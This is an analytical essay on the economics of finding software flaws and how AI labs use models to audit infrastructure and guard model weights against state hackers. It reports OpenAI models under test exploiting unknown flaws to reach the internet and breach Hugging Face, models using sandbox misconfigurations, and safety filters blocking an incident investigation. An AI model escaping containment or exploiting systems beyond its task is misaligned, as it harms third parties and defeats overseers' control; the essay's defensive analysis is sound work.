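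*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, circulated in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005) makes the best-known case against looking for flaws. It compares two ways a flaw can become public. In the first, an honest researcher finds the flaw and tells the software's maker, who publishes a warning together with a fix. Attackers learn about the flaw from the warning and break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix, doing damage C_pub. In the second, an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it secretly until someone notices, doing damage C_priv. The maker then publishes a warning and a fix, and the public attacks follow as before, so the total damage is C_priv + C_pub.

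It is always worse if an attacker finds the flaw first. But an honest researcher who keeps quiet doesn't necessarily bring that about, because perhaps nobody else will ever find the flaw. If p is the probability that an attacker will, publishing reduces the expected damage only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

This means the secret attacks must do more than (1/p − 1) times as much damage as the public ones. If p is 50%, they only have to do more damage than the public ones. If p is 10%, they have to do more than nine times as much.

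Rescorla tried to estimate p from a public catalogue of flaws. He assumed that people find a program's flaws in random order. If the number of flaws is limited, each repair leaves fewer to find, and discoveries should slow down. If discoveries don't slow down, the supply is effectively endless, and two people will hardly ever find the same flaw. He found only weak signs of a slowdown. On the reading most favourable to repair, people found half of the remaining flaws every two and a half to three and a half years, but the supply may not have been shrinking at all.

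Rescorla argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, it is better for the damage to come later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, publishing a flaw immediately is worthwhile only if a flaw that attackers find first does at least 12% more total damage than one that researchers find first. He doubted that it does, citing an estimate that secret attacks come to light after about a month, whereas public attacks continue for much longer because users are slow to install fixes.

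He concluded that the evidence didn't justify the effort people were putting into routine searches for flaws, and suggested moving some of that effort to faster patching and better recovery from attacks. He made an exception for research into automatic ways of finding flaws, which he thought might "very well be worthwhile".

The assumption that flaws are found in random order is weak. In the 2004 mailing-list thread *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla replied that this was an open question. He also had no measure of how hard people were searching, so a steady rate of discovery could come from an endless supply of bugs or from a shrinking supply that more and more people were searching.

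Ozment and Schechter got a clearer answer in *Milk or Wine* (2006) by studying fifteen versions of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years. They separated the code in the first version from code that developers added later. At the end of the study, 61% of the lines were unchanged from the first version, and 62% of the flaws reported during the study had been in that version. The rate of new reports in this original code fell over time, with strong statistical evidence for the decline. Old code does get safer, but it takes years, and the decline began later and was slower than Ozment had estimated from less data in 2005.

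Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both programs became more secure, but newer developers didn't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from fixing old mistakes, while new code continues to introduce more. OpenBSD is an unusually favourable case because so much of its code stays the same. vLLM's developers make hundreds of changes in a single release, so they have much less time to fix old code before it is replaced.

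Rescorla also mentioned an important exception for AI labs. If a software maker can fix a flaw without revealing it, the fix doesn't lead to public attacks. He thought this was generally impossible for open-source software, where anyone can read the fix, but possible for private software. A lab can privately fix flaws in its own serving code, which keeps C_pub close to zero. A fix is then worthwhile whenever the expected damage from a secret attack exceeds the cost of the engineers' time. So even someone who accepts Rescorla's whole argument should want labs to audit their private code.

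### How often two people find the same flaw

The probability p in Rescorla's inequality is close to the rediscovery rate, the share of known flaws that someone else finds independently. Two groups published measurements of this rate in 2017, and their results looked very different.

For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart obtained the records of a private group that found zero-days and built working exploits for customers. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Other people found and made public 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public.

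Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often at least two separate parties reported the same flaw to the software's maker. They used only flaws of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, where they included medium ones:

| Software | Years | Flaws | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
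| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

These figures come from a corrected version of the study. The first version counted some cases in which Google's automatic testing system reported the same bug twice, and removing them lowered the rate for Chrome. The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. It rests on two duplicates and excludes Heartbleed, which two teams found within days of each other after it had been in the code for years. OpenSSL's records credit only one of the teams.

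Much of the gap between the two studies comes from the kinds of flaws they examined. The private group kept flaws that were useful for attacks, and about 60% of them were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues counted every serious flaw that anyone reported in four open-source projects, including ones that many people could have found. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes paying people to report bugs, suggest that less serious flaws get more duplicate reports. The duplicate rate was 16.9% for its most serious category and 28.1% for the next.

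The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw only if it became public, while Herr and colleagues counted any second report that reached the maker before a patch came out. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report. People have little reason to report a flaw after the patch, so any later rediscoveries are missing from the data.

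The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Ablon and Bogart estimated the average life of 6.9 years with a model that assumes a constant risk of discovery. At that risk, about 13.5% of flaws would become public each year, which is more than twice their yearly figure of 5.76% and close to the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found. The mismatch is probably partly because they based the average life on 127 flaws with known dates and a clear outcome, while the yearly figure also seems to include flaws of unknown status and flaws that disappeared when developers rewrote the code.

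Neither study could count flaws that two governments had both found and kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics' main concern isn't quite how often zero-days become public. Flaws found and kept secret matter most to a lab worried about attacks by a state, and the published rates are best read as minimums.

Ablon and Bogart's data also undercut Rescorla's assumption that secret attacks come to light in about a month. The group's flaws stayed secret for years. None of the researchers Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a customer had exposed a flaw by using it, although they rarely learned what customers did with the exploits. If skilled attackers can use a flaw secretly for years, C_priv is much larger than Rescorla supposed, at least for the few targets they care about most.

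### What changes when everyone uses similar models

People who use the same tools tend to find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues found that people often rediscover a flaw with similar or even identical tools, such as an open-source fuzzer. Ablon and Bogart noted that even deeply buried flaws could have a high rediscovery rate if many researchers used the same techniques. Language models are also shared tools, since a few companies make the best ones and attackers can rent or download models that defenders also use.

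Two early signs make it more plausible that rediscovery is becoming more common. OpenAI's Codex Security independently identified the mistakes behind four of six flaws that the developers of dnsmasq, a common networking program, fixed in one release. Anthropic's list of findings also contains many duplicates. Neither is comparable to the 2017 rates, since the dnsmasq case is a single example and the duplicates come from one company's models.

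A higher rediscovery rate strengthens the case for finding and fixing flaws. At a rate of 5.76%, secret attacks must do more than 16 times as much damage as public ones before publishing a flaw does more good than harm. At 12.7% the figure falls to about 7, and at 21.9% to less than 4. A higher rate also makes a government's secret stock of flaws become obsolete sooner, because other people's audits will remove more of them.

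But the high rate that makes an audit valuable also makes it more dangerous to leave the findings unfixed. When few people could find a given flaw, a maintainer could usually take six months to fix it without harm. If an ordinary user of a good model can find it in an afternoon, the same delay is much riskier.

Two users of the same model may find more of the same flaws than a user of that model and a state's specialists would. Herr and colleagues mention the common belief that the US National Security Agency relies heavily on mathematicians, which would lead it to find an unusual number of flaws in encryption. A state may also have models that nobody else can use. An audit with a public model is a good defence against attackers who use that model, but a less certain one against attackers who search differently.

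### How many flaws have to go?

An attacker needs to find only one usable flaw, while a defender has to remove all of them. Rescorla cites Ross Anderson's theoretical argument that a large number of hard-to-find flaws therefore favours the attacker.

Suppose that a piece of software has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. The attacker finds each of them with a probability of 10%. Before the attacker starts, defenders remove a share d of the flaws, without knowing which ones the attacker would have found. A given flaw is still there with probability 1 − d, so the attacker ends up holding it with probability 0.1 × (1 − d). The chance that the attacker holds at least one of the 100 is

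1 − (1 − 0.1 × (1 − d))^100

The table's last column gives the chance of a break-in when the attacker must get through three separate layers, each with 100 flaws of its own and all audited equally well.

| Share of flaws removed | Flaws the attacker holds, on average | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least one in all three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 4 | 98% | 95% |
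| 80% | 2 | 87% | 65% |
| 90% | 1 | 63% | 25% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 39% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |

Removing the first 60% of flaws achieves almost nothing, because an attacker who would have had ten ways in still has four. Most of the benefit comes after defenders have removed 90%. A lab could therefore fix thousands of flaws and be hardly any safer from a capable attacker. The number of fixes wouldn't reveal this, because security depends on how many flaws remain, which is much harder to count. Three bad layers of defense are nearly as weak as one, but layers help a great deal once each of them is fairly good.

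The example assumes that the flaws defenders find are unrelated to those the attacker finds, and dropping this assumption changes the result more than anything else. Suppose that the attacker has a 19% chance of finding each of 50 easy flaws and a 1% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones, so the average is still 10%. If the defenders search in a similar way to the attacker, they might remove all 50 easy flaws and ten of the hard ones. That is still 60% of the flaws, but the attacker's chance of holding at least one falls from 98% to about 33%. If the defenders search very differently and remove the 50 hard flaws and ten easy ones, the attacker is almost certain to have a way in.

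When similar models find similar flaws, whoever searches first gains a lot. Defenders also benefit from auditing with several different models and with human experts, because a single model may miss flaws that another kind of search would find.

New code makes defense harder. If defenders have removed 95 of 100 flaws and an update adds five new ones, ten remain, and the attacker's chance rises from 39% to 63%. An audit therefore becomes less useful as the code changes. This is a bigger problem for inference servers, which change every week, than for a mature program such as OpenBSD.

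Better attackers have a similar effect. If a stronger model raises the attacker's chance of finding each flaw from 10% to 30%, a lab that has removed 95% of its flaws faces a 78% chance that the attacker has found at least one of the rest. The lab would have to remove more than 98% to bring the risk back to its previous level.

Layers help to the extent that they fail independently. If three layers rely on the same kernel or encryption library, one flaw there can break all of them. In the worst case, removing 95% of flaws leaves a 39% chance of a break-in, the same as with a single layer. If one model audited all three layers and missed the same kind of flaw in each, the effect would be similar but milder.

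The example is too pessimistic in some ways. Few flaws are enough for a break-in by themselves, so an attacker may need several that work together, and many flaws are useless to a thief because they only crash a program. The example also leaves out stolen passwords and dishonest employees, which no software audit would remove. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real lab, but most of the protection comes from the last few percent regardless of the exact figures.

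### From report to repair

A flaw counts as removed in this example only when the fixed version is running on the machine. Reporting a flaw to a maintainer does not yet protect anyone, and most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November 2026. After a patch comes out, users still have to install it, and attackers can read the advisory in the meantime.

Attackers can try to exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure. In April 2026, the maintainers of LMDeploy, an inference server developed in China by Shanghai AI Laboratory, released version 0.12.3 to fix a flaw in the part that loads images for a model (CVE-2026-33626). The server didn't check where an image address led, so an outsider could make it send requests to private systems on its own network. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that someone tried to exploit the flaw 12 hours and 31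 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. The target was a decoy server that Sysdig, a security company, had set up to attract such attempts.

The 12-hour figure depends on which notice one counts from. LMDeploy's own project page had carried a notice since 18 April, three and a half days before the attempt, and the US vulnerability database had created its entry about 30 hours before it. Sysdig left out the project's notice because only people watching that project would see it, but a determined attacker might well have been watching. Sysdig set up the decoy only after the advisory had appeared on the main page, so it couldn't have recorded an earlier attempt. The true delay could have been longer or shorter than 12 hours, depending on which notice the attacker read and whether this was the first attack.

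No public exploit code existed at the time, but the advisory named the affected file and explained which check was missing. According to Sysdig, it was detailed enough to work out an attack from the text alone. Sysdig thinks language models make this step much faster because such an advisory is almost a ready-made prompt. That is plausible, but Sysdig presents no evidence that this attacker used a model.

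The case is more worrying because LMDeploy isn't especially popular. It had fewer than 8,000 GitHub stars, roughly a tenth as many as the leading inference servers. Sysdig reports that in the previous six months it repeatedly saw attackers exploit serious flaws in inference servers, model gateways and AI agent tools within hours of an advisory, regardless of how many people used the software. Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks, and a decoy records attempts, not successful break-ins. Still, an operator who installs updates once a month would have been exposed for most of that month.

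In Ablon and Bogart's older data, skilled developers took a median of 22 days to turn a newly found flaw into a working exploit, and did so within a week in just under a third of cases. Comparing those 22 days with the 12 hours for the LMDeploy flaw exaggerates how much difference AI has made, because the two figures measure different things. Many of the older exploits had to work reliably on several versions of a program, and the LMDeploy flaw required much less work.

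In the NEAR AI break-in, the intruder used the SGLang flaw before there was a patch. Installing patches faster wouldn't have helped, but finding the flaw earlier might have.

A lab can shorten some of these delays itself. When it finds a flaw in an open-source program, it can repair its own copy that day, without waiting for the maintainers. If it then reports the flaw, other users get the fix too, but they are exposed from when the fix becomes public until they install it. The lab also needs to learn promptly about flaws that other people find. This is a reason to watch the projects it relies on, not just the advisories, since the first public sign of the LMDeploy flaw appeared in the project itself days before the main advisory.

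More detailed advisories help defenders decide how urgent an update is, but they also help attackers. Vaguer ones would slow down only some attackers, because anyone can compare an open-source program before and after a fix. In 2004, Rescorla mentioned rumours that attackers were doing the same with closed-source patches, which takes far more work. Language models can do much of that work, so vague advisories probably delay attackers less than they used to.

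### The open letter's limited window

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter on this problem. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarised this as a warning that only months remain to prepare.

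The letter predicts that attacks using AI will become much more common and sophisticated in the coming months, because models around the world are improving. But it also predicts that defenders can make software much more secure than it is now if they act quickly, because AI gives them new ways to repair weaknesses that have built up over years.

The first prediction rests on problems that already exist. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months* lists problems the companies named, including years of unpatched software, weak logins, excessive permissions and outdated systems. Organisations could tolerate many of these problems while attackers needed time and skill to exploit them. The LMDeploy case and the backlog of unpatched findings support this part of the argument.

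The evidence for the second prediction is more mixed. OpenBSD and Firefox became safer as people fixed old flaws, and AI could do years of that work in months. But the predicted improvement requires defenders to fix old flaws faster than developers add new ones, and users to install the fixes. Many of the letter's main examples, such as hospitals and water treatment plants, have old systems that are hard to update. Several companies that signed the letter sell AI models or security services, so they have a commercial interest in both its warning and its proposed remedy.

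Both predictions could easily be true. In the worked example, removing the first 60% of the flaws hardly reduces the attacker's chances, and in open-source software each of those repairs also reveals to attackers a flaw that some users haven't fixed yet. Intense auditing could therefore make users who are slow to update less safe before it makes everyone safer. How long they remain less safe depends more on the speed of repair than on the speed of discovery, because discovery is already well ahead.

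An AI lab has some advantages over a hospital. It has skilled engineers, controls much of its own software, and can get the newest models before almost anyone else. It also has more to gain from removing old flaws. The exploits in Ablon and Bogart's study lasted nearly seven years on average, so a state may still know of flaws that its specialists found well before AI systems could find them. An audit now could remove some of these flaws even if the lab never learned that anyone else knew about them.

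But a lab has less to gain from software becoming safer later. A hospital that recovers from an attack this year can benefit fully when its systems improve. If a thief copies a lab's model weights this year, the lab can't undo the theft, and later repairs can protect only later models.

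## How are AI labs using AI to audit the software they run?

Several AI companies say they now use their own models to look for flaws in their own systems, hoping to fix them before thieves can exploit them. Much of what they have published describes plans or methods. They publish findings less often, partly because listing the weak points of their own data centres would also inform attackers.

### Software from outside

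On 22 May 2026, Anthropic committed to scanning any open-source package it adopts "in the future". A scan at that point is easy to act on, because a lab can still choose a different package before other software depends on it. But the commitment doesn't cover packages Anthropic was already using. It's also unclear whether it covers later versions of a package that has already passed, and one scan would not be enough for fast-changing software such as vLLM.

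Anthropic has checked some of its older software through Project Glasswing. It said in May that it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, and that these projects underpin much of its own infrastructure. Anthropic hasn't named most of the projects in which it reported flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether those projects include software that handles Claude's weights.

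According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), OpenAI models under test in July used previously unknown flaws in a third-party package service that OpenAI hosted to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the problem afterwards. If the models could find those flaws while trying to pass a test, OpenAI could presumably have found them earlier by using the same models to audit the service.

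### Research environments

OpenAI plans audits of that kind. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it is developing tools that use its own models to regularly test the security of its research environments. It wants the tests to cover software components, supporting services and how the infrastructure is configured. Covering configuration is important because an audit of source code alone would not have found the exposed Ray clusters.

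OpenAI is also working towards "continuous agentic red teaming", in which AI agents keep attacking its research systems under controlled conditions to find weaknesses. Its existing security teams are doing the initial assessments. The company lists all this under "Changes made", but describes most of it as still in progress and gives no results.

Anthropic started earlier, and has been using its models since it developed Mythos Preview to probe its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it trains and tests models. In August 2026 it said it was also having unreleased models try to escape from its virtualization software, so that it could patch any weaknesses they found. It asks outside organisations that test its models to run similar checks on their own sandboxes before each evaluation, under close human supervision.

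Anthropic hasn't published a count of the weaknesses its models found, but it has reported a related result. Automated monitors searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for escapes. In the evaluations that ran inside Anthropic's sandbox tooling, they found no case in which a model broke through the boundary to reach something outside. They did find several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic was still fixing these at the end of August. The result is modest and depends on the monitors having detected everything important, but it suggests that labs can find configuration mistakes by watching what capable models do in an environment as well as by having them read its code.

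Someone still has to fix the flaws that audits find. In April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences because it thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its protection. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. It also retired old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services, which removed any flaws in them, including those no audit had found.

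In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It withholds some details to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable but makes the target hard for outsiders to check. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of its data centres and for the security of the machines it manages directly.

The roadmap also reports that Anthropic's automated red-teaming system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons when attacking the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. The roadmap gives no comparable figures for attacks on the software that protects the weights.

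### Code and settings in production

Mistakes introduced between audits stay in place until the next audit, so Anthropic has an automated system review changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. Google Cloud does something similar on a larger scale. Betz and Shah (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, describe AI agents that compare the designs of new products with more than 200 security requirements, scan the code, and write and test repairs, which human engineers review. Once a product is running, another system checks whether its settings still follow the company's security rules.

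Betz and Shah warn that fewer than 7% of the flaws reported by simple AI scans may be real. They present their own system as the solution but don't say what share of its reported flaws are real or how many it has found. Google Cloud's *Vulnerability management with AI* states that Google uses AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own infrastructure. Popa and Flynn (2025) of Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, presented CodeMender, an agent that repairs insecure code. It is unclear how much of this work covers the clusters that hold Gemini's weights.

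A Microsoft system codenamed MDASH helped researchers find 16 flaws in Windows' networking and login software, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s agentic security system found four critical Windows RCE flaws* (May 2026). Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) lists ten more from the company's June security update. Seven of the ten could allow remote code execution, including one in the Windows kernel with a severity score of 9.8.

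Three of the June flaws were in Hyper-V, the hypervisor Microsoft uses in its Azure cloud. A serious flaw in it could expose a model that a company runs on rented hardware. Microsoft says its engineering teams for Windows, Azure and identity systems now use MDASH alongside their existing reviews. The CVEs are better evidence than a description of a method, because each corresponds to a specific repair, but they don't show how many flaws MDASH missed.

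MDASH succeeded on 96.5% of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, and failed on 52. In ten of those 52, it identified the right flaw but then dismissed it as a false alarm. A lab with few engineers needs strict filtering to keep the list of findings manageable, but stricter filtering may discard more real flaws.

Anthropic names NVIDIA among Glasswing's launch partners, so NVIDIA has had access to Mythos Preview since April. NVIDIA's advisories rarely credit AI tools, so it is hard to know whether the model found any of the driver flaws it fixed in May. Meta isn't a named partner, but it may be among the more than 40 other organisations that received early access, or it may audit its software with its own models.

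### Who may use the strongest auditing models

An AI company can audit its own software with its best model as soon as training ends. Everyone else's access depends on the company's rules, which have to account for misuse because a model that is good at finding flaws for defenders is also good at finding them for attackers.

Anthropic first restricted Mythos Preview to Glasswing's roughly 50 organisations. On 2 June, it extended access to about 150 more in over 15 countries, many of which provide power, water, healthcare or communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported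 that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had access.

That criterion makes sense for protecting the public, but it works poorly for weight theft. A small AI company might have a dangerous model but few customers, and the theft of its weights might not interrupt anyone's service.

Anthropic later released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards. As rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains, the public Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. The difference is that Fable 5 comes with broader classifiers, separate programs that block certain requests and answers. By late August, Anthropic had several routes in place or on the way, which Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes:

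| Route | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Approved organisations | Direct use of Mythos 5 |
| Claude Security | Companies with a Claude Enterprise plan | A Mythos 5 scan of their own code, with suggested patches |
| Partners' security products (planned) | Customers of those products | Specific results, such as a patch or an alert |
| Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals whom Anthropic has vetted | Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks, and Mythos-class models later |
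| Claude Fable 5 | The public | General use, with blocks on cyber work that could also serve attackers |

Claude Security and the partners' products are based on the idea that a model is riskiest when someone can instruct it directly. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and patches for their own code can't ask the model to write an attack. This lets Anthropic offer the model's defensive skill to far more companies than it would trust with direct access to the model.

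These rules work only while Anthropic controls the weights. The classifiers are separate from the model, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 without the blocks. A lab that releases a safeguarded version of a powerful model therefore has to guard that version's weights as carefully as the restricted version's.

Governments can also restrict access to models. Anthropic reported that the US government had used export controls to halt all use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Both were available again by August, but a company that relied on either for audits would have needed another model in the meantime.

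### Delay for attackers, obstacles for defenders

Restricted access is useful mainly because it gives defenders time to make repairs. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. By that estimate, the head start could end as early as December 2026. Many AI companies buy chips or rent computers from the first partners, so they benefit from the repairs even if they never had access.

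Some people doubt that the restriction delays attackers much. Fortune (2026) described researchers who think smaller, freely available models can already do much of what Mythos Preview can. Their main evidence is AISLE's limited experiment with small open models. If they are right, the restriction also does less harm than its critics fear, since a maintainer without access to Mythos could get similar help from an open model. Both the benefits and the harms of the restriction are greatest if Mythos Preview is much better than the open models.

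Small projects have the most to lose in that case. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations were in Glasswing in June, so at most one in a thousand of those expected to need the tools had direct access. The free scanning service Anthropic launched in October helps some open-source projects by sending them findings, but they can't direct the search.

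The rules can also exclude software that a company depends on but doesn't own. Derek Johnson of CyberScoop reported that an early version of Claude Security was only for code that a company owned, not for open-source projects or code licensed from others. In August, Anthropic still described the tool as scanning "code you own". The restriction keeps people from searching for flaws in other people's software. But a start-up that serves its model with vLLM may own very little of the code that handles its weights, so an audit limited to its own code would miss most of the inference server.

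Another problem is that safeguards on public models can block investigations of attacks. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse when it investigated the July break-in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company tried to use leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the evidence contained attack commands. A filter can't easily distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out based on the text alone.

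Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which it ran on its own machines. Running the model locally also meant that Hugging Face didn't have to send the attack data and any stolen passwords to another company. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models without the restrictive filters.

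Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, slightly overstated the problem when she argued in SecureWorld's report that no leading AI company offered a verified way for incident responders to get around the filters. Anthropic had begun its Cyber Verification Program by May, although its list of uses covered vulnerability research, penetration testing and simulated attacks and didn't mention investigating real ones. OpenAI had a programme that it could let Hugging Face join. An organisation under attack can't wait for someone to verify its identity, but security teams can apply in advance. Kelley's advice to keep a tested model on one's own machines as a backup also makes sense. Hugging Face could do this quickly because running open models is its business. A hospital or a small software project would probably have found it much harder.

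The episode does not justify banning all cyber work or removing all safeguards. Broad filters delay defenders when time matters most, while a capable attacker can avoid them by using an open model. The attacker may also be an AI agent running without the usual filters, as in July. Verification reduces the delay for defenders if companies can complete it before an emergency and it covers the work they will need to do.

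### Paying for open-source repairs

A lab that fixes a bug in its own copy of an open-source program has to reapply the fix to each new version until the maintainers adopt it. AI labs therefore have a practical reason to help maintainers, besides the public benefit.

In April, Anthropic pledged $4 million in donations alongside its usage credits for Glasswing. The Linux Foundation said that $2.5 million would go to two of its security efforts, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The $4 million would come to less than $800 for each of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by 2 November. That might pay an experienced engineer for about a day, and some repairs take much longer.

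AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced $12.5 million in new funding through Alpha-Omega from five companies: AWS, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. AWS gave $2.5 million. If the other four gave the same amount, Anthropic's share may be the $2.5 million it announced in April, so adding the two announcements could count that money twice.

In August, Anthropic added a much larger sum, $35 million in Claude credits, for organisations that help open-source projects repair flaws, automate scanning and patching, or make whole classes of attack impossible. Maintainers can use credits to test a reported flaw or draft a patch, but credits can't be used to pay a volunteer to take time off from another job. They are also spent on Anthropic's own product. Since maintainers' time is now scarcer than reports of flaws, cash may often do more good than the same amount in credits.

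John Bambenek, a consultant quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, objected that one-time grants don't create lasting security programmes. This seems right for software under constant development, since a grant that pays for an extra engineer for one year won't cover the new code, and new flaws, of the next.

A newer effort supplies engineers as well as money. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared team for handling serious flaws in important open-source software (Linux Foundation, 2026). *Linux Foundation launches Akrites to fix open source flaws* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the founders, but not Meta. Akrites gives maintainers a single channel for reports. Without one, the maintainers of a popular library can receive five differently worded reports of the same flaw in a week and have to work out that they match.

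Akrites will also repair packages itself as a "maintainer of last resort". A participant on Openwall's mailing list stressed in August that this applies only to packages with no active maintainer. If a package has an active maintainer, Akrites offers its fixes on the maintainer's terms, so an overworked volunteer can still take weeks to review and release them.

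## Could today's labs keep their weights from a state's hackers?

Public evidence suggests that the leading labs could probably keep out criminals, but not a capable state that made a serious attempt. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. RAND designed that level to stop criminal syndicates, not leading states.

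### The December 2026 ratings

The newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the story independently.

Anthropic's objection casts more doubt on the exact rating than on the general conclusion. An outside reviewer can miss a company's secret controls, which would make the rating too low, but also can't see forgotten accounts, misconfigured servers or unpatched drivers, which would make it too high.

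Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council staff member who has examined both labs' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3 and that even level 3 was "well below what you need" against a country like China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the labs' spending on security did not match the dangers they describe. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes her as saying that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Nobody in this exchange claimed that either lab had reached level 4, the first level meant for state hackers.

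A state might want to steal a lab's undisclosed discoveries as well as its weights. Faisal notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that such discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. A written account of one might fill only a few pages, so a system that monitors the network for huge outgoing files wouldn't detect its theft.

### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

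Anthropic's own documents support the general conclusion. Since May 2025 the company has protected its strongest models under a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Its policy said this standard should stop hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy excluded sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, and state programmes that combine several steps into a novel attack.

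Little had changed by August 2026. According to rud.is's summary, an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still puts sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days out of scope. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar for defending against these attackers. Its claim about competitors is an informed guess, since it can't inspect their security, but it fits the reported rating for OpenAI.

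Whether an attack is in scope therefore depends on the method as well as the attacker. The scope includes a state that tries the same known trick on thousands of companies, but not one that prepares a new attack for Anthropic alone. Anthropic also tries to stop an ordinary employee who misuses their access, but does not claim to stop a skilled one recruited by a foreign intelligence service. RAND's level 3 covers insiders as well as criminals, so this gap may be one reason the reviewers placed Anthropic slightly below that level.

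AI auditing could help much more against a chain of zero-days than against a recruited employee. The chain needs several unfixed flaws, so an audit that removes one may break it. An employee with legitimate access to the weights may not need any flaw.

When it introduced ASL-3, Anthropic said it used more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. The August report lists ten. Five of these mainly address stolen accounts and dishonest staff:

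- two people must approve access to weights
- staff log in with hardware security keys
- only authorised devices can connect
- the most powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour
- the system rejects sensitive commands from unapproved locations

The rest include a list of permitted programs, limits on outgoing data, and central monitoring. These controls could still work even if an audit misses a flaw. But Anthropic removed from the public version its caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell how completely it applies those six.

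Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. The company keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies. It thinks AI models and the attackers who use them are improving faster than defences. It also argues that closing off other ways to copy a model makes stealing the weights more attractive.

In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were using distillation against US frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report on Chinese AI models that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. Distillation is cheap and needs no break-in, but it yields only an imitation of the original model. If labs manage to block it, some of those who relied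 on it may decide that the original weights are worth trying to steal.

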